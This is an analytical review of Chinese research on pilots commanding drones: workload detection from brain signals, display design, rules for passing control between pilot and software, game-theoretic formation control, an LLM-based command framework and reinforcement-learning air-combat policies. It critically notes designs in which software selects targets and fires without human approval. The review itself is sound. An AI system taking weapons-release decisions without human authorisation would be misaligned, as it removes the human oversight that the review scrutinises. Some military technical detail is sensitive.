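*Event-related potential characteristics of human/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative commanders* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of workload in the brain responses of people commanding drones. *Analysis of P300 Evoked Potentials to Determine Pilot Cognitive States* defines an event-related potential as a change in the brain's voltage tied to a specific event, such as a symbol lighting up. The P300 is a positive wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after the event.

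The published tables compare each participant's responses under low and high load. Such a test has one fewer degree of freedom than participants, so the 16 degrees of freedom in the tables imply 17 participants. The last column here applies the Bonferroni correction by multiplying each p-value by six, the number of P300 tests.

| Electrode | Position | t (low minus high load) | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
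| F3 | Front left | −2.330 | 0.033 | 0.198 |
| Fz | Front middle | −0.902 | 0.381 | 1 |
| F4 | Front right | 2.456 | 0.026 | 0.156 |
| C3 | Centre left | −1.539 | 0.143 | 0.858 |
| Cz | Centre middle | −0.493 | 0.629 | 1 |
| C4 | Centre right | 1.529 | 0.146 | 0.876 |

Before correction, two of the six sites have p-values below the usual limit of 0.05. Under high load, the P300 value was higher at the front left and lower at the front right. Neither result stays below 0.05 after correction, even with Holm's less strict method, which gives 0.156 and 0.165. Correction is necessary because six independent tests have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 when load has no effect. Yan and colleagues also tested an earlier wave, the P200, at four sites, where the lowest p-value was 0.097.

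There may still be a real effect. Readings at both left-hand sites changed in one direction, and readings at both right-hand sites changed in the other. A new experiment could check this pattern with a single planned test of the difference between left and right. A study of only seventeen people could also miss a modest effect.

Even if confirmed, an average difference would be a weak basis for changing an individual pilot's authority. If the result at F4 is accurate and responses are normally distributed, the signal would shift in the expected direction in about seven people out of ten. A system that relied on it would mistake high load for low in the other three.

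### What 95 per cent accuracy means in flight

In 2026, two Chinese groups reported very accurate workload classifiers, which combine many features of a signal. One team, from AVIC's flight control institute and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, recorded brain waves by electroencephalogram (EEG) during simulated flights and collected NASA-TLX workload ratings (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Research on Pilot Workload Identification Based on EEG*). According to the abstract, their neural network correctly identified the workload level in 98.2 per cent of the test set. The strength of the signal at different frequencies tracked rising workload better than its shape over time. The team proposed the method for civil aviation safety and pilot training.

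*CLNet* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Beihang, added heart and muscle signals to the EEG and reached 95.1 per cent, according to its abstract. The system updates its assessment within milliseconds and shows it on a screen. The data came from airfield traffic patterns, which are standard circuits around a runway and have a few familiar phases. In combat, a pilot would also be tensing against hard turns, talking on the radio and supervising drones, so a classifier trained on circuits may not detect overload there.

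Neither abstract makes clear whether the program was tested on pilots who were absent from its training data. If the same pilots were used for both training and testing, the program may have learned their personal patterns, and a new pilot would need a calibration session first.

Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms when overload is rare. Suppose a detector takes a reading every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, and is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the pilot is overloaded. If the pilot is overloaded for 5 per cent of the hour, the detector catches about 17 of the 18 overloaded readings and raises about 17 false alarms in the other 342. A rule that handed authority to the drones at every alarm would do so wrongly about half the time.

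### Changing the display

A less drastic way to relieve an overloaded pilot is to change the display without reassigning any decisions. *Evaluation of Intelligent Auxiliary Information Presentation Mode for Collaborative Flight Formation* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares five displays in a simulator study at Beihang. The participants, 36 male students, commanded a crewed aircraft and three drones, one each for reconnaissance, jamming and attack. The full text is public.

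The original display listed 39 items about targets and weather at once. For a typical ground target, eight of these concerned ground targets in general and only five concerned that particular target. The display that users liked best showed only the relevant items, and only when an event required them. The average NASA-TLX score was 10.1 with the original, 8.3 with this version, and 8.0 with another in which the information followed the target across the map. Users liked the last version slightly less, perhaps because the moving text disrupted their search habits.

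The operator still identified the targets, judged the threat and issued the instructions with every display, so workload fell by about a fifth without handing any decision to a machine. The tasks involved one target at a time and the participants were not pilots, so the reduction in a real cockpit could be larger or smaller. In a later Beihang study, *Cognitive load assessment study of interfaces for dynamic tasks* (2026), a "Level 3" interface again came out best, this time for tasks in extreme weather.

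Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked on the same problem at the Air Force Engineering University in *A study on design and multimodal evaluation of intuitive interfaces*. They gave one group a traditional interface and another an "intuitive" one. According to the abstract, NASA-TLX scores were lower with the intuitive interface (p = 0.003). They suggest showing a drone's intentions with flashing cues and familiar colours, which could help a pilot spot a bad decision in time to intervene. They also recorded the P300 and eye movements, but used them to evaluate the interface, not to control it.

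The best display can depend on workload. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual adjustment method of MUM-T situation map for cognitive enhancement*, blurred the background of the situation map and varied its contrast while participants worked under simulated overload. In their abstract, they recommend medium contrast throughout, with low or medium blur at lower load and medium or high blur at higher load. A display that adjusted blur automatically would need its own classifier and threshold, but a wrong adjustment would usually do less harm than a wrong change of authority.

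In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, these displays automate information acquisition and analysis but leave decisions and actions to the pilot. They can still influence those decisions. For example, if a filter hides the houses beside a radar site because they aren't information about the radar, the pilot can refuse to fire but may not see the reason to.

### How close the studies come to a loop

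None of these studies of crewed-uncrewed teams uses a pilot's live signals to change what the drones may do. The mode-switching rules of Duan and colleagues come fairly close as described, but the outline of their method doesn't show that their workload model takes live readings from a pilot.

The most complete example comes from outside aviation. In *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Yin and Wang, 2017), seven graduate students in Shanghai managed the air in a simulated spacecraft cabin. They controlled one, three or four systems, such as oxygen and temperature, by hand while a computer ran the rest. Every ten seconds, a classifier put the student's workload into one of five classes. Trained on each student's data from one day, it classified about 80 per cent of the next day's data correctly.

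The body signals contributed little to that figure. Zhang, Yin and Wang defined the five classes by how well the student was controlling the cabin, and their classifier gives a weight of 0.8 to recent measured performance, 0.18 to its own earlier predictions, and 0.02 to the brain and heart signals. A version without measured performance missed every period of "very high" load for the two students whose results the paper reports in detail. Performance in the cabin can be scored continuously, because the oxygen is either within its limits or not, but an air battle has no such score. The researchers note that some tasks cannot supply the data.

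If predicted performance falls short of perfect by less than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, nothing changes. A shortfall between 0.2 and 0.8 moves one task to the computer, and a larger one moves two. In the simulation, load fell and performance improved, but no student experienced a handover. Whenever the number of tasks changed, the program drew a random recording of the same student handling the new number. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out the time a person needs to adjust after suddenly getting tasks back.

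Luo, Dai and colleagues apply the idea to an airliner cockpit in *A dynamic function allocation method for single pilot operations in commercial aircraft*. Their method increases automation when the single pilot's workload is high and decreases it when workload is low, to keep the pilot aware of the situation. A forecast of how well pilot and machine will perform together triggers the change, and reinforcement learning improves the allocation over time. According to the abstract, experiments in a low-fidelity simulator, with physiological monitoring and personal ratings, supported the method. It is unclear from the abstract whether the physiological data triggered the changes in automation or were used only to evaluate the method.

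Che and colleagues say that wearing the sensors can disturb the test, so they used the NASA-TLX questionnaire with five trained drone pilots instead. They also say that learning to allocate authority during operation has been little explored because of the uncertainties involved.

### Authority that flickers

Suppose the drones may change their own routes whenever the pilot's workload score is above 0.7. If the scores, taken ten seconds apart, were 0.68, 0.72, 0.69, 0.73 and 0.68, the drones would gain and lose this authority twice in 40 seconds. The pilot's workload has hardly changed, and the differences may be noise, but the pilot now has to keep track of whether the drones can change their own routes.

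In the cabin simulation, the first controller could reallocate tasks every ten seconds, and the number of manual tasks swung up and down. Zhang, Yin and Wang cite earlier flight simulator work which found that frequent reallocation may raise workload, so a controller meant to reduce the pilot's workload could add to it. Their second controller held each change for 30 seconds, and both workload and performance improved further in the simulation.

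Some flicker would remain even with better sensors, because a handover lowers the score that triggered it. If a pilot's score is 0.75 with route changes to approve and 0.60 without them, a threshold of 0.7 passes the job to the drones. The score then drops to 0.60, so the job returns to the pilot and the score rises to 0.75 again. Using two thresholds can break the cycle. For example, the drones might gain the authority above 0.7 and lose it only below 0.5. The gap between the thresholds has to be at least as large as the drop in score that the handover causes, which is 0.15 here. With a lower threshold of 0.65, the cycle would continue.

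Wide gaps and long holds may leave the drones with authority after the pilot is free to take it back. Averaging several readings also reduces flicker, but it delays help when the load rises suddenly. Some Chinese researchers use game theory to decide when control should pass, but any automatic trigger needs protection against rapid reversals.

Each transfer can also introduce errors. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Research progress on key technologies for human factors design*, list mismatched modes, inconsistent control settings and failed communication among the risks when one ground station passes a drone to another. A mismatch could also occur between a pilot and a drone if, for example, the pilot expects the drone to wait for permission but it is set to carry out its proposal unless the pilot vetoes it.

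That misunderstanding could be fatal in a missile launch, though none of these studies ties weapons release to workload. Suppose a drone requests permission to fire when the pilot's score is 0.69. Ten seconds later, before the pilot has answered, the score reaches 0.72 and the level changes to veto, so the drone will now fire unless the pilot objects in time. A rule that every proposal keeps the level at which the drone made it would prevent this accident. However, the next proposal would start under veto, and stopping it would depend on an objection from a pilot whom the system has just classified as overloaded.

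## Transferring control of flight and formation

A pilot hands control of an aircraft to the autopilot and takes it back when needed. Chinese flight control researchers have extended this arrangement to drones, and most recently to deciding what formation a group of drones should fly in.

### Layers in a 2015 design

Hu, Yang and Zhang of Beihang proposed a layered decision system for crewed aircraft and armed drones in *The design and analysis of hierarchical decision-making for manned/unmanned cooperative engagement* (2015). In such a system, each layer usually sets the task for the one below. For example, an order to approach a radar from the north becomes a route, the route becomes a series of turns and climbs, and each turn becomes a set of control-surface movements. According to the abstract, the framework covers the decisions of both the pilots and the drone. They simulated three cases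 and claim only that the system works for similar missions.

Layers give designers convenient places to divide authority. For example, a pilot might keep the route and leave the turns to the drone. But that division can be fixed, and the abstract doesn't describe any transfer of authority between pilot and drone during the mission.

A later Beihang paper, *Distributed Cooperative Control of Human–UAV Swarm Based on State Observation* (2025), describes three tiers at which a person can intervene in a drone swarm. The researchers simulated a tracking and rescue mission. Their software limits the commands a drone can follow, to keep it clear of obstacles. This limit can conflict with the pilot's authority. The abstract does not make clear which takes precedence if, for example, the pilot orders two drones to fly 20 metres from a cliff and the software's minimum is 30 metres.

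### Blending commands or handing them over

Che and colleagues, at AVIC's flight control institute, describe several ways for a person and a machine to work together. In allocation control, each has separate tasks. In traded control, either can have full control and pass it to the other under set conditions. One of their examples is a robot arm that a person steers by brain signals until it nears an object, and then camera software takes over. Another is a remotely controlled robot that returns to base when it loses its signal.

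In direct shared control, the person and the machine both send commands at the same time, and something has to combine them. The simplest way is a weighted average:

command = k · machine's command + (1 − k) · pilot's command,

where k is between 0 and 1. At k = 0 the pilot flies alone, and at k = 1 the machine does.

Averaging works well if the pilot's and the machine's commands have roughly the same aim and one is more precise. It can fail badly if the commands are in different directions. Suppose k is 0.7, the machine commands full left rudder and the pilot commands full right. The aircraft gets 40 per cent left rudder, which matches neither command. If the pilot steers to pass a mountain on the left and the machine steers to pass it on the right, an even blend flies the aircraft straight at it.

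Traded control avoids this problem, but a sudden handover can jolt the aircraft. If the machine is holding 60 per cent left rudder and the pilot's pedals are centred, the rudder snaps to centre when the pilot takes over. A designer can prevent this by lowering k from 1 to 0 over a few seconds, which combines the two methods.

*A Swift and Omnidirectional Formation Approach based on Hierarchical Reorganization* (2024) applies a similar idea to changes in a formation's leadership. It uses a "power transfer function" to smooth the change and describes this as a redistribution of authority. "Authority" here refers to which member leads the formation, so the word alone doesn't show that a decision has passed to or from a person.

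### Recovering from a spin

Che and colleagues tested blended control in a spin, in which a stalled aircraft rotates as it falls. Five trained drone pilots flew a simulated aircraft whose behaviour was based partly on wind tunnel tests. After one to five minutes of level flight, a disturbance pushed the aircraft into a stall. In one arrangement, the pilots had only a screen display to help them. In the other, the system combined their commands with an algorithm's, using a coefficient set in advance.

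| Pilot | Workload, screen only | Workload, blended | Recovery, screen only | Recovery, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.33 | 59.33 | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | 79.67 | 59.16 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 66.67 | 56.33 | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 77.33 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 71 | 52.67 | 0% | 100% |

Each pilot repeated the test four times. If that means four attempts with each arrangement, as the percentages suggest, the pilots recovered once in 20 attempts with the screen and 19 times with blended control. The researchers also used the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, because a success rate alone would not show whether the pilot's workload had eased. The average workload score fell from 75.4 with the screen to 47.5 with blended control. Nearly half of the total drop came from pilot 4, whose score fell to 10, far below the others, but the average for the other four still fell from 74.9 to 56.9.

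The improvement in recovery is too large to dismiss, even with five people. But Che and colleagues did not test the algorithm by itself or report the coefficient, so the results don't show whether blending is better than a complete handover. If the algorithm could recover the aircraft every time by itself, a complete handover would be simpler, and blending would only add the pilots' mistakes. But the pilot's share might save the aircraft if the algorithm sometimes misjudged the spin.

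The algorithm shared command of one aircraft's engine and control surfaces. Its share stayed constant during the test because the coefficient was fixed, so the experiment shows the benefit of sharing control but not of transferring it. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to show that their method works in more complex tasks, such as search and rescue.

### From one aircraft to a formation

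A formation controller gives each drone a slot, such as 300 metres behind the crewed aircraft and 200 metres to its left. Changing the formation means changing these distances, and the controller then works out how each drone reaches its new slot. *Tracking oriented formation control*, by Xin, Kang and Liu, deals with drones that change formation while following a crewed aircraft, even as the connections between the drones change. Solving this hard control problem does not determine who chooses the slots.

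*Formation transformation strategy for manned/unmanned aerial vehicle formation based on human-machine cooperation* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2020) lists the parameters of a simulated formation change, which include a virtual spring, a damper and a repulsive force. In controllers of this type, the spring generally pulls a drone towards its slot, the damper stops it from overshooting, and the repulsive force pushes aircraft apart, in this simulation when they come within 50 metres of each other.

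The crewed aircraft flies straight at Mach 0.8 at a height of 8,000 metres. The drones can reach Mach 0.9, which is only about 31 metres per second faster, so a drone one kilometre behind its slot needs at least half a minute to catch up. If the pilot takes back control during that time, the drones will be scattered between two formations. A transfer rule therefore has to specify whether they finish the change, return to their old slots or hold their positions until the pilot decides.

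*Three-Dimension Cluster Space Formation Control of Manned/Unmanned Aerial Team* (Huo and Duan, 2024) presents a method that lets one operator on the crewed aircraft supervise and control several drones at once without steering each one. Cluster space control generally describes a group by a few quantities, such as its centre, direction and size. The operator could widen the group by a fifth, for instance, and the software would convert this into a movement for each drone. The operator sends fewer commands but still decides what the group should do. Huo and Duan's next step was to let that decision pass to the drones.

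### How a Stackelberg game works

Their method of transfer uses a Stackelberg game. *CoNav-UAV* (2026), a paper on aerial navigation, defines this as a game in which a leader commits to an action and a follower observes it and chooses the best reply. The leader anticipates that reply when choosing the action.

An example with invented scores shows why the order matters. A crewed aircraft and its drones are approaching a narrow valley. The pilot can keep control of the formation's shape or hand it over to the drones' software. The software can wait for orders or regroup the drones into a column. The pilot starts with 1 point, gets 1 more for keeping control, and gets 2 more if the drones regroup early. The software gets 1 point if it waits while the pilot has control or regroups while it has control, and 0 otherwise. Each cell gives the pilot's score first.

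| | Software waits | Software regroups |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot keeps control | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Pilot hands over control | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the pilot keeps control, because doing so earns an extra point whatever the software does. The software's best response is to wait. This outcome is the game's Nash equilibrium, and the pilot gets 2 points.

The pilot now commits first. If the pilot keeps control, the software waits and the pilot gets a payoff of 2. If the pilot hands over control, the software regroups the drones and the pilot gets a payoff of 3, so the pilot hands over control.

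If the software commits first, the pilot will keep control of the formation whatever the software does, so the software waits. If the pilot commits first, the drones control the formation, even though the four pairs of scores are the same.

The pilot's 3 points also depend on a binding commitment to leave the software in control. Once the drones start to regroup, the pilot could raise that score to 4 by taking control back. Software that predicted this would have waited, leaving the pilot with 2 points or fewer. Designers usually want a pilot to be able to intervene at any moment, which rules out a binding commitment. A designer could require the pilot to leave the software in control for, say, 30 seconds except in an emergency, but would then have to define an emergency.

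### Huo and Duan's transfer method

*Game-Based Human-Swarm Shared Formation Control Authority Transfer of Manned-Unmanned Aerial Team* (Huo and Duan, 2026) describes a way to transfer authority over formation control between a human pilot and a group of drones. According to the abstract, Huo and Duan divide cooperation between the crewed aircraft and the drones into five levels of formation autonomy. They use a Stackelberg game to design the transfer and give the drones control laws for the different levels. A control law is the formula that turns a drone's current position and its goal into a flight command.

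The abstract does not name the five levels. As an illustration, the pilot might place every drone by hand at the first level, and at the second choose the formation's shape and let the drones find their own slots. At the third, the software might propose shapes for the pilot to accept. At the fourth, it might choose among shapes the pilot has allowed, and at the fifth, any shape it calculates to be best. Huo and Duan may divide the range differently, and their levels may not include one at which the drones wait for permission.

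Duan's work at Beihang, described in his group's 2025 book, used fixed rules to switch between five modes of cooperation. A game-theoretic scheme instead calculates what each side should do, given what the other will do. The two schemes may use the same five modes, but the matching number is weak evidence for this because five is a common choice.

The players in the valley example correspond to Huo and Duan's pilot and drone group, but the roles of leader and follower are harder to match. If the pilot leads, the pilot commits to a command or a level of autonomy and the drones respond. If the software leads, it has to predict the pilot's response, which requires a model of the pilot. *CoNav-UAV* shows that prediction is difficult even when the follower is a program. Calculating the follower's best response to every possible leader would take too much computing, so the method uses the follower's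 current behaviour as an approximation. Huo and Duan's abstract does not state who leads, although in the valley example the choice of leader alone determined who got control.

The abstract also omits the payoffs. The reported results suggest that they probably depend on how well the drones change formation and how much control work the pilot has to do. If so, giving heavy weight to reducing the pilot's work would readily shift control to the drones, but the pilot might keep control if the payoffs gave heavy weight to the pilot's preferred formation.

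Huo and Duan write that they use the Stackelberg game for "the Nash equilibrium solution". The Stackelberg outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the leader moves first and the follower has a planned reply to every move. In the valley example, however, it differs from the Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous choices. Without the equations, it is unclear which equilibrium they mean.

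In simulation, according to the abstract, the method achieved the "optimal" change of formation over time and reduced the pilot's control workload. "Optimal" presumably means best by the model's own payoffs, so different payoffs could favour another formation. The abstract gives no figure for the reduction and mentions neither human participants nor a flight test. As in the 2015 study of limited intervention, the workload may be a count of commands rather than a measure of mental load. The result supports the claim that the method can transfer formation control between the two sides of the model, but it does not show whether a pilot would find the transfer helpful.

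### What would set off a transfer

Huo and Duan do not identify a trigger for transferring control in their abstract. In a game, a transfer can happen when the payoffs change enough to make a different choice best. In the valley, early regrouping is worth 2 points to the pilot and keeping control is worth 1, so the pilot hands over. Over open country, regrouping might be worth only half a point, which is less than keeping control, so control would return to the pilot. Terrain is the trigger here, but a designer could also let the payoffs depend on the threat, the state of the data link or a workload score.

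*Shared Autonomy*, which describes work by Banik and Hovakimyan, criticises robotic systems for blending human and machine commands by rules of thumb. The two propose a framework whose transfer rule is easier to inspect. *Flip-Team* (2026) derives explicit thresholds for passing authority between a person and a machine, taking into account the probability that the person will override the machine. In numerical tests, including one on holding a vehicle's lateral position, its method performed better in the worst case than arrangements with fixed authority. The switching was also sensitive to the override probability, so a poor estimate of how often a pilot steps in could transfer control at the wrong time.

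*Flip-Team* assumes that the person and the machine have the same goal. *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008) allows that an operator and a machine may rank operating modes differently, and treats the right to select the mode as a second level of authority. A game can settle such a disagreement by calculation, but the designer decides much of the outcome in advance by setting the payoffs.

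*Leader–Follower Formation Reconfiguration Control for Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Multiplayer Stackelberg–Nash Game* (2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses a related game to rearrange a formation of drones. All the players are drones, so no authority passes to or from a pilot.

### Control of a formation is not control of its weapons

If drones that choose their own formation spread out to avoid a missile battery, one of them may come close enough to a radar to fire on it. But even the highest level of formation autonomy does not authorize the software to fire.

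Success with formations is not evidence that software can be trusted with targeting. A formation controller can measure how far each drone is from its slot and correct the error moments later, but it has no comparable way to measure whether a vehicle beside a radar is a launcher or a civilian lorry. Blending commands also doesn't work for weapons, because an aircraft can follow 70 per cent of one rudder command and 30 per cent of another but cannot partly launch a missile.

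## Learned and language-based decision systems

A pilot can tell a human wingman to search to the left and expect them to work out the height, speed and radar settings. Chinese researchers have tried two ways to let a drone follow such orders. One uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to match the pilot's words to actions the drone can perform. The other trains software in simulated battles until it can choose actions by itself, with or without a goal from the pilot.

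### From a sentence to a search pattern

In *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework Based on LLM*, Shi, Li and colleagues built a system of the first kind for a pilot who flies the aircraft and commands drones alone. They argue that an extra operator would make a fighter heavier and less agile, although one of them works for the company that builds the two-seat J-20S. The full text is public.

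Each drone takes off with a library of ready-made routines, such as searching an area or launching a missile. The language model selects from these routines but doesn't create new ones. In one of the paper's examples, the order "Aircraft 1 search for targets in the direction of 30 degrees" goes through five stages.

1. The software on aircraft 1 puts the order into a standard question asking whether this aircraft has to carry it out. The language model must answer 1 for yes or 0 for no.
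2. If the answer is 1, a second question lists the routines and asks which one matches the order best. The model answers with a number.
3. The drone starts the search routine, which has four steps: turn, climb to 8,000 metres, switch on the radar, and fly level at Mach 0.85 until a new target appears.
4. During each step, the software describes the drone's situation and asks the model whether the step is finished. At 5,000 metres the climb is 3,000 metres short and the permitted error is 100, so the model should answer 0.
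5. Conventional control software turns each step into rolls, climbs and changes of speed, and then into movements of the control surfaces and throttle.

A language model is an odd choice for the fourth stage, because one line of ordinary code can check whether 3,000 is less than 100 correctly every time.

When a routine ends and the pilot has given no further order, the drone moves on to a default.

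| Routine | What follows by default |
|---|---|
| Fly in formation with the crewed aircraft | Nothing |
| Break away from a target | Formation |
| Search for targets | Missile launch |
| Launch a missile | Missile guidance |
| Guide a missile | Search |
| Take over guidance of another aircraft's missile | Search |
| Evade a missile | The previous task |
| Avoid a collision | The previous task |

An order to search therefore starts a cycle in which the drone finds a target, prepares to launch, fires, guides the missile and searches again, without the pilot having to order an attack. The cycle is interrupted only in the launch routine, where the drone must ask the crewed aircraft for authorisation and wait until the pilot grants it before firing.

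Shi and colleagues require permission, level 5 on the American scale, for every launch, which is stricter than the 2008 rule of "manual and rarely veto". They also require permission for low-altitude dives, and only the crewed aircraft can confirm targets. A drone needs no permission to evade a missile or avoid a collision, because it might not survive if it waited for an answer.

The system's weak point is how it recognises the pilot's approval. The request step ends when the pilot authorises the launch, but the language model judges whether each step has ended. The paper describes no separate lock on the missile, so a single misjudgement by the model could take the drone from requesting permission to firing. A conventional lock that releases only on a signal from the cockpit would remove this risk and be much easier to build than the rest of the system.

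### One engagement with the clock stopped

Shi and colleagues tested the framework in one simulated engagement, in which a crewed aircraft and two drones faced two crewed enemy fighters about 150 km away. The researchers typed the orders, and iFlytek's Spark 3.5 Max, a Chinese language model, interpreted those meant for the drones.

The drones first searched 20 degrees to either side of the crewed aircraft. The enemy detected the crewed aircraft but not the drones, which reflect little radar energy from the front. Each drone then received an order to attack one of the two enemy fighters. About 85 km from the enemy, the crewed aircraft fired a missile at each fighter, and its pilot authorised the drones to do the same. At about 60 km, the pilot handed guidance of the crewed aircraft's two missiles to the drones and turned away. Missiles hit both fighters.

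The researchers conclude that the framework effectively reduces the pilot's burden, but they didn't measure workload. They also paused the simulation while someone typed an order or the model generated a response, and those delays would matter in a real fight. If each side flew head-on at Mach 0.85 to 1.2, they would close from 85 to 60 km in roughly 35 to 50 seconds. Over that distance in the simulation, the pilot fired two missiles, authorised two more launches and began a dive. The turn away and two further orders to the drones followed, possibly with enemy missiles already on their way.

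The test was also easy for the language model. The framework is meant to let pilots use non-standard language, but the orders followed a template giving the drone's number, the target's number and the description of a routine. The model therefore mostly had to match a phrase with a near-copy of itself. The run does show that the parts work together on one prepared mission. However, the simulated data link had no delays or lost messages, so the run doesn't show how a drone behaves while waiting for an authorisation that cannot arrive.

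### How a drone learns to fight

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulation and receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results. Over many rounds, it adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, to collect more reward. Designers don't have to specify the right move for every situation, but they must decide what earns a reward and which actions the policy can choose. The policy can learn when to launch a missile only if launching is one of those actions; otherwise, something else in the simulation launches missiles or none are launched.

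The clearest example of a policy that fires weapons comes from AVIC's aircraft design institute in Shenyang. In *Research on air combat decision algorithm based on proximal policy optimization*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023) simulate two teams, each with one crewed aircraft and four drones. Proximal policy optimisation is a form of reinforcement learning that steadies training by limiting how much each update can change the policy. The paper's full text is public.

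Every second, the policy for each aircraft produces 12 numbers. Three give the position to fly to, one gives the speed, and two give the forces for accelerating and turning. Another is the launch command, which is either 0 or 1, and the last five select one of the five enemy aircraft as the target. The software therefore chooses the target and when to launch, with no approval step. No pilot is available to give approval, because a fifth neural network flies the crewed aircraft in the same way.

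The crewed aircraft still matters to the rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Losing the aircraft itself | −5 if crewed, −1 if a drone |
| Destroying the enemy's crewed aircraft | +5 |
| Destroying an enemy drone | +1 |
| Firing at the enemy's crewed aircraft | +0.5 |
| Firing at an enemy drone | +0.1 |
| Guiding a missile towards the crewed aircraft | +0.02 |
| Guiding a missile towards a drone | +0.01 |

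Drones also earn rewards for approaching enemies that threaten their crewed aircraft, so they learn to protect it by attacking those enemies or luring them away.

The trained team won 70 to 80 per cent of its matches against a team that followed written rules. About 70 per cent of its defeats came from running out of missiles. The rewards may partly explain this, since a shot at the enemy's crewed aircraft earns 0.5 even if it misses. The rule-based team, by contrast, stopped firing at a crewed aircraft once four missiles were heading for it.

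Rebalancing the rewards could probably stop the policy from wasting missiles. The simulation's more serious flaw as preparation for weapons release is that every possible target is an enemy. The policy was never penalised for hitting an airliner or a friendly aircraft, so training gave it no incentive to learn to hold fire when a target's identity was in doubt. A high win rate in this simulation is not evidence of that skill.

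Learning manoeuvring and firing together is also technically awkward, because a turn can be slightly tighter or looser while a launch either happens or doesn't. In *Air combat joint strategy learning based on a dual-loop framework*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this problem for air combat in general. Their abstract doesn't mention a crewed aircraft leading drones.

### Where the pilot's intention enters

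Three naval aviation researchers, Li, Han and Wang, had already applied reinforcement learning to crewed and uncrewed aircraft as one system in 2020, according to the abstract of *Deep Reinforcement Learning With Application to Air Confrontation Intelligent Decision-Making*.

 

A companion model by the same group adds the pilot's intentions. It defines four typical ones, each with its own optimisation model, and the drones act within whichever applies. In simulation, several drones cooperated well under the crewed aircraft's guidance. The public abstract doesn't name the four intentions, but one such as "protect me" would presumably reward different behaviour from "attack". It describes the drones' actions only as continuous. Continuous actions suit turns and speeds, but a weapon launch would need an extra rule, such as firing whenever a given value exceeds zero. The abstract doesn't mention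 firing, so it is unclear whether the policy controls it.

The 2023 air combat study by Liu and colleagues, from Xijing University and the Air Force Engineering University, puts drones under a pilot's limited supervision. It plans routes by combining a search modelled on ant colonies with a faster conventional method, and it uses no reinforcement learning. Each drone can only turn left, turn right or fly straight.

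The crewed aircraft chooses the rule the drones use to pick targets. The rule can send each drone after the enemy it has the greatest advantage over, the one that threatens it most, or the one that ranks highest on a combination of the two. The crewed aircraft stays behind the fight, mostly on autopilot, and jams the enemy's radar.

Nobody in this simulation decides to fire. When an enemy comes within 60 km and inside the drone's 60-degree radar cone, the program works out the chance of a hit and settles the result by chance. The probability is

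p = δ · e^(−b·d) + w,

where d is the distance, b and w are constants, and δ is 1 if the enemy cannot aim back and 0.5 if it can. A drone therefore does best by approaching from the side or behind. This is a reasonable shortcut in a study of manoeuvring, but it means that every victory includes shots that neither the pilot nor the drone chose to take.

Two teams of four drones were about evenly matched in 20 fights. When one side gained a crewed aircraft, it won noticeably more often. Liu and colleagues credit both the pilot's help with decisions and the jamming. They don't report testing either alone, or describe a person choosing between the target rules, so the jamming may account for the whole improvement.

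Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train several aircraft together for coordinated strikes in *Research on intelligent decision-making methods for coordinated attack by manned aerial vehicles*. They start from policies pre-trained on related tasks and use a graded curriculum. Their abstract reports that the learned strategy attacks efficiently and survives well in a detailed flight simulation. It also claims that the strategy can guide real operations, which goes well beyond what a simulation can show.

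The public record includes the policy's 50 inputs but not its actions. The inputs describe three friendly aircraft and one enemy, mostly by position, distance, angle and speed. None is labelled as the number of missiles left, though two are unexplained. A policy without this information is more likely to control only manoeuvring, with a separate rule for launching missiles. This evidence is weak, however, and it remains unclear how the paper treats firing.

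*Human-Centered UAV–MAV Teaming in Adversarial Scenarios via Target-Aware Intention Prediction* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes drones that act without an order from the pilot. They infer which target the pilot means to attack and join in, as a teammate with a "tacit understanding" would. According to the abstract, the method worked efficiently in a game the researchers built. The abstract mentions "attack actions" without listing them, so it is unclear whether a drone could fire based on its guess.

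### What an explanation can give the pilot

A trained neural network stores its policy as a large set of numbers, which do not show the reasons for its choices. In *Hierarchical Intent-Driven Air Combat Decision Making with Bidirectional Temporal Modeling*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025) list poor interpretability and limited ability to cope with new situations among the common faults of reinforcement learning in air combat. Software is interpretable if a person can find out why it chose an action, which lets a pilot predict what a drone will do next and spot a decision that rests on a mistake.

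One approach is to keep the neural network and explain its decisions. *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to help pilots understand the basis of drones' decisions. According to the abstract, the method first finds the key decision points in a stretch of flight, then uses Shapley values, a tool from game theory, to calculate how much each input contributed at those points.

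In an example with invented numbers, a drone's score for turning towards an enemy is 0.2 without information about the enemy's distance or heading, 0.5 with distance alone, 0.3 with heading alone and 0.8 with both. Distance adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Heading adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8.

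If the explanation shows that distance led to the turn, the pilot can check the distance. But the calculation doesn't show whether the distance was right, so the explanation will look just as clear if the radar is tracking a decoy. The method also seems to need a stretch of flight to analyse, so it is easier to use in a debriefing than in the seconds before a shot. The public table in the paper by Xiong and colleagues lists ten manoeuvres, from level flight to loops and combat turns, but not a missile launch.

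### Rules that a pilot can read

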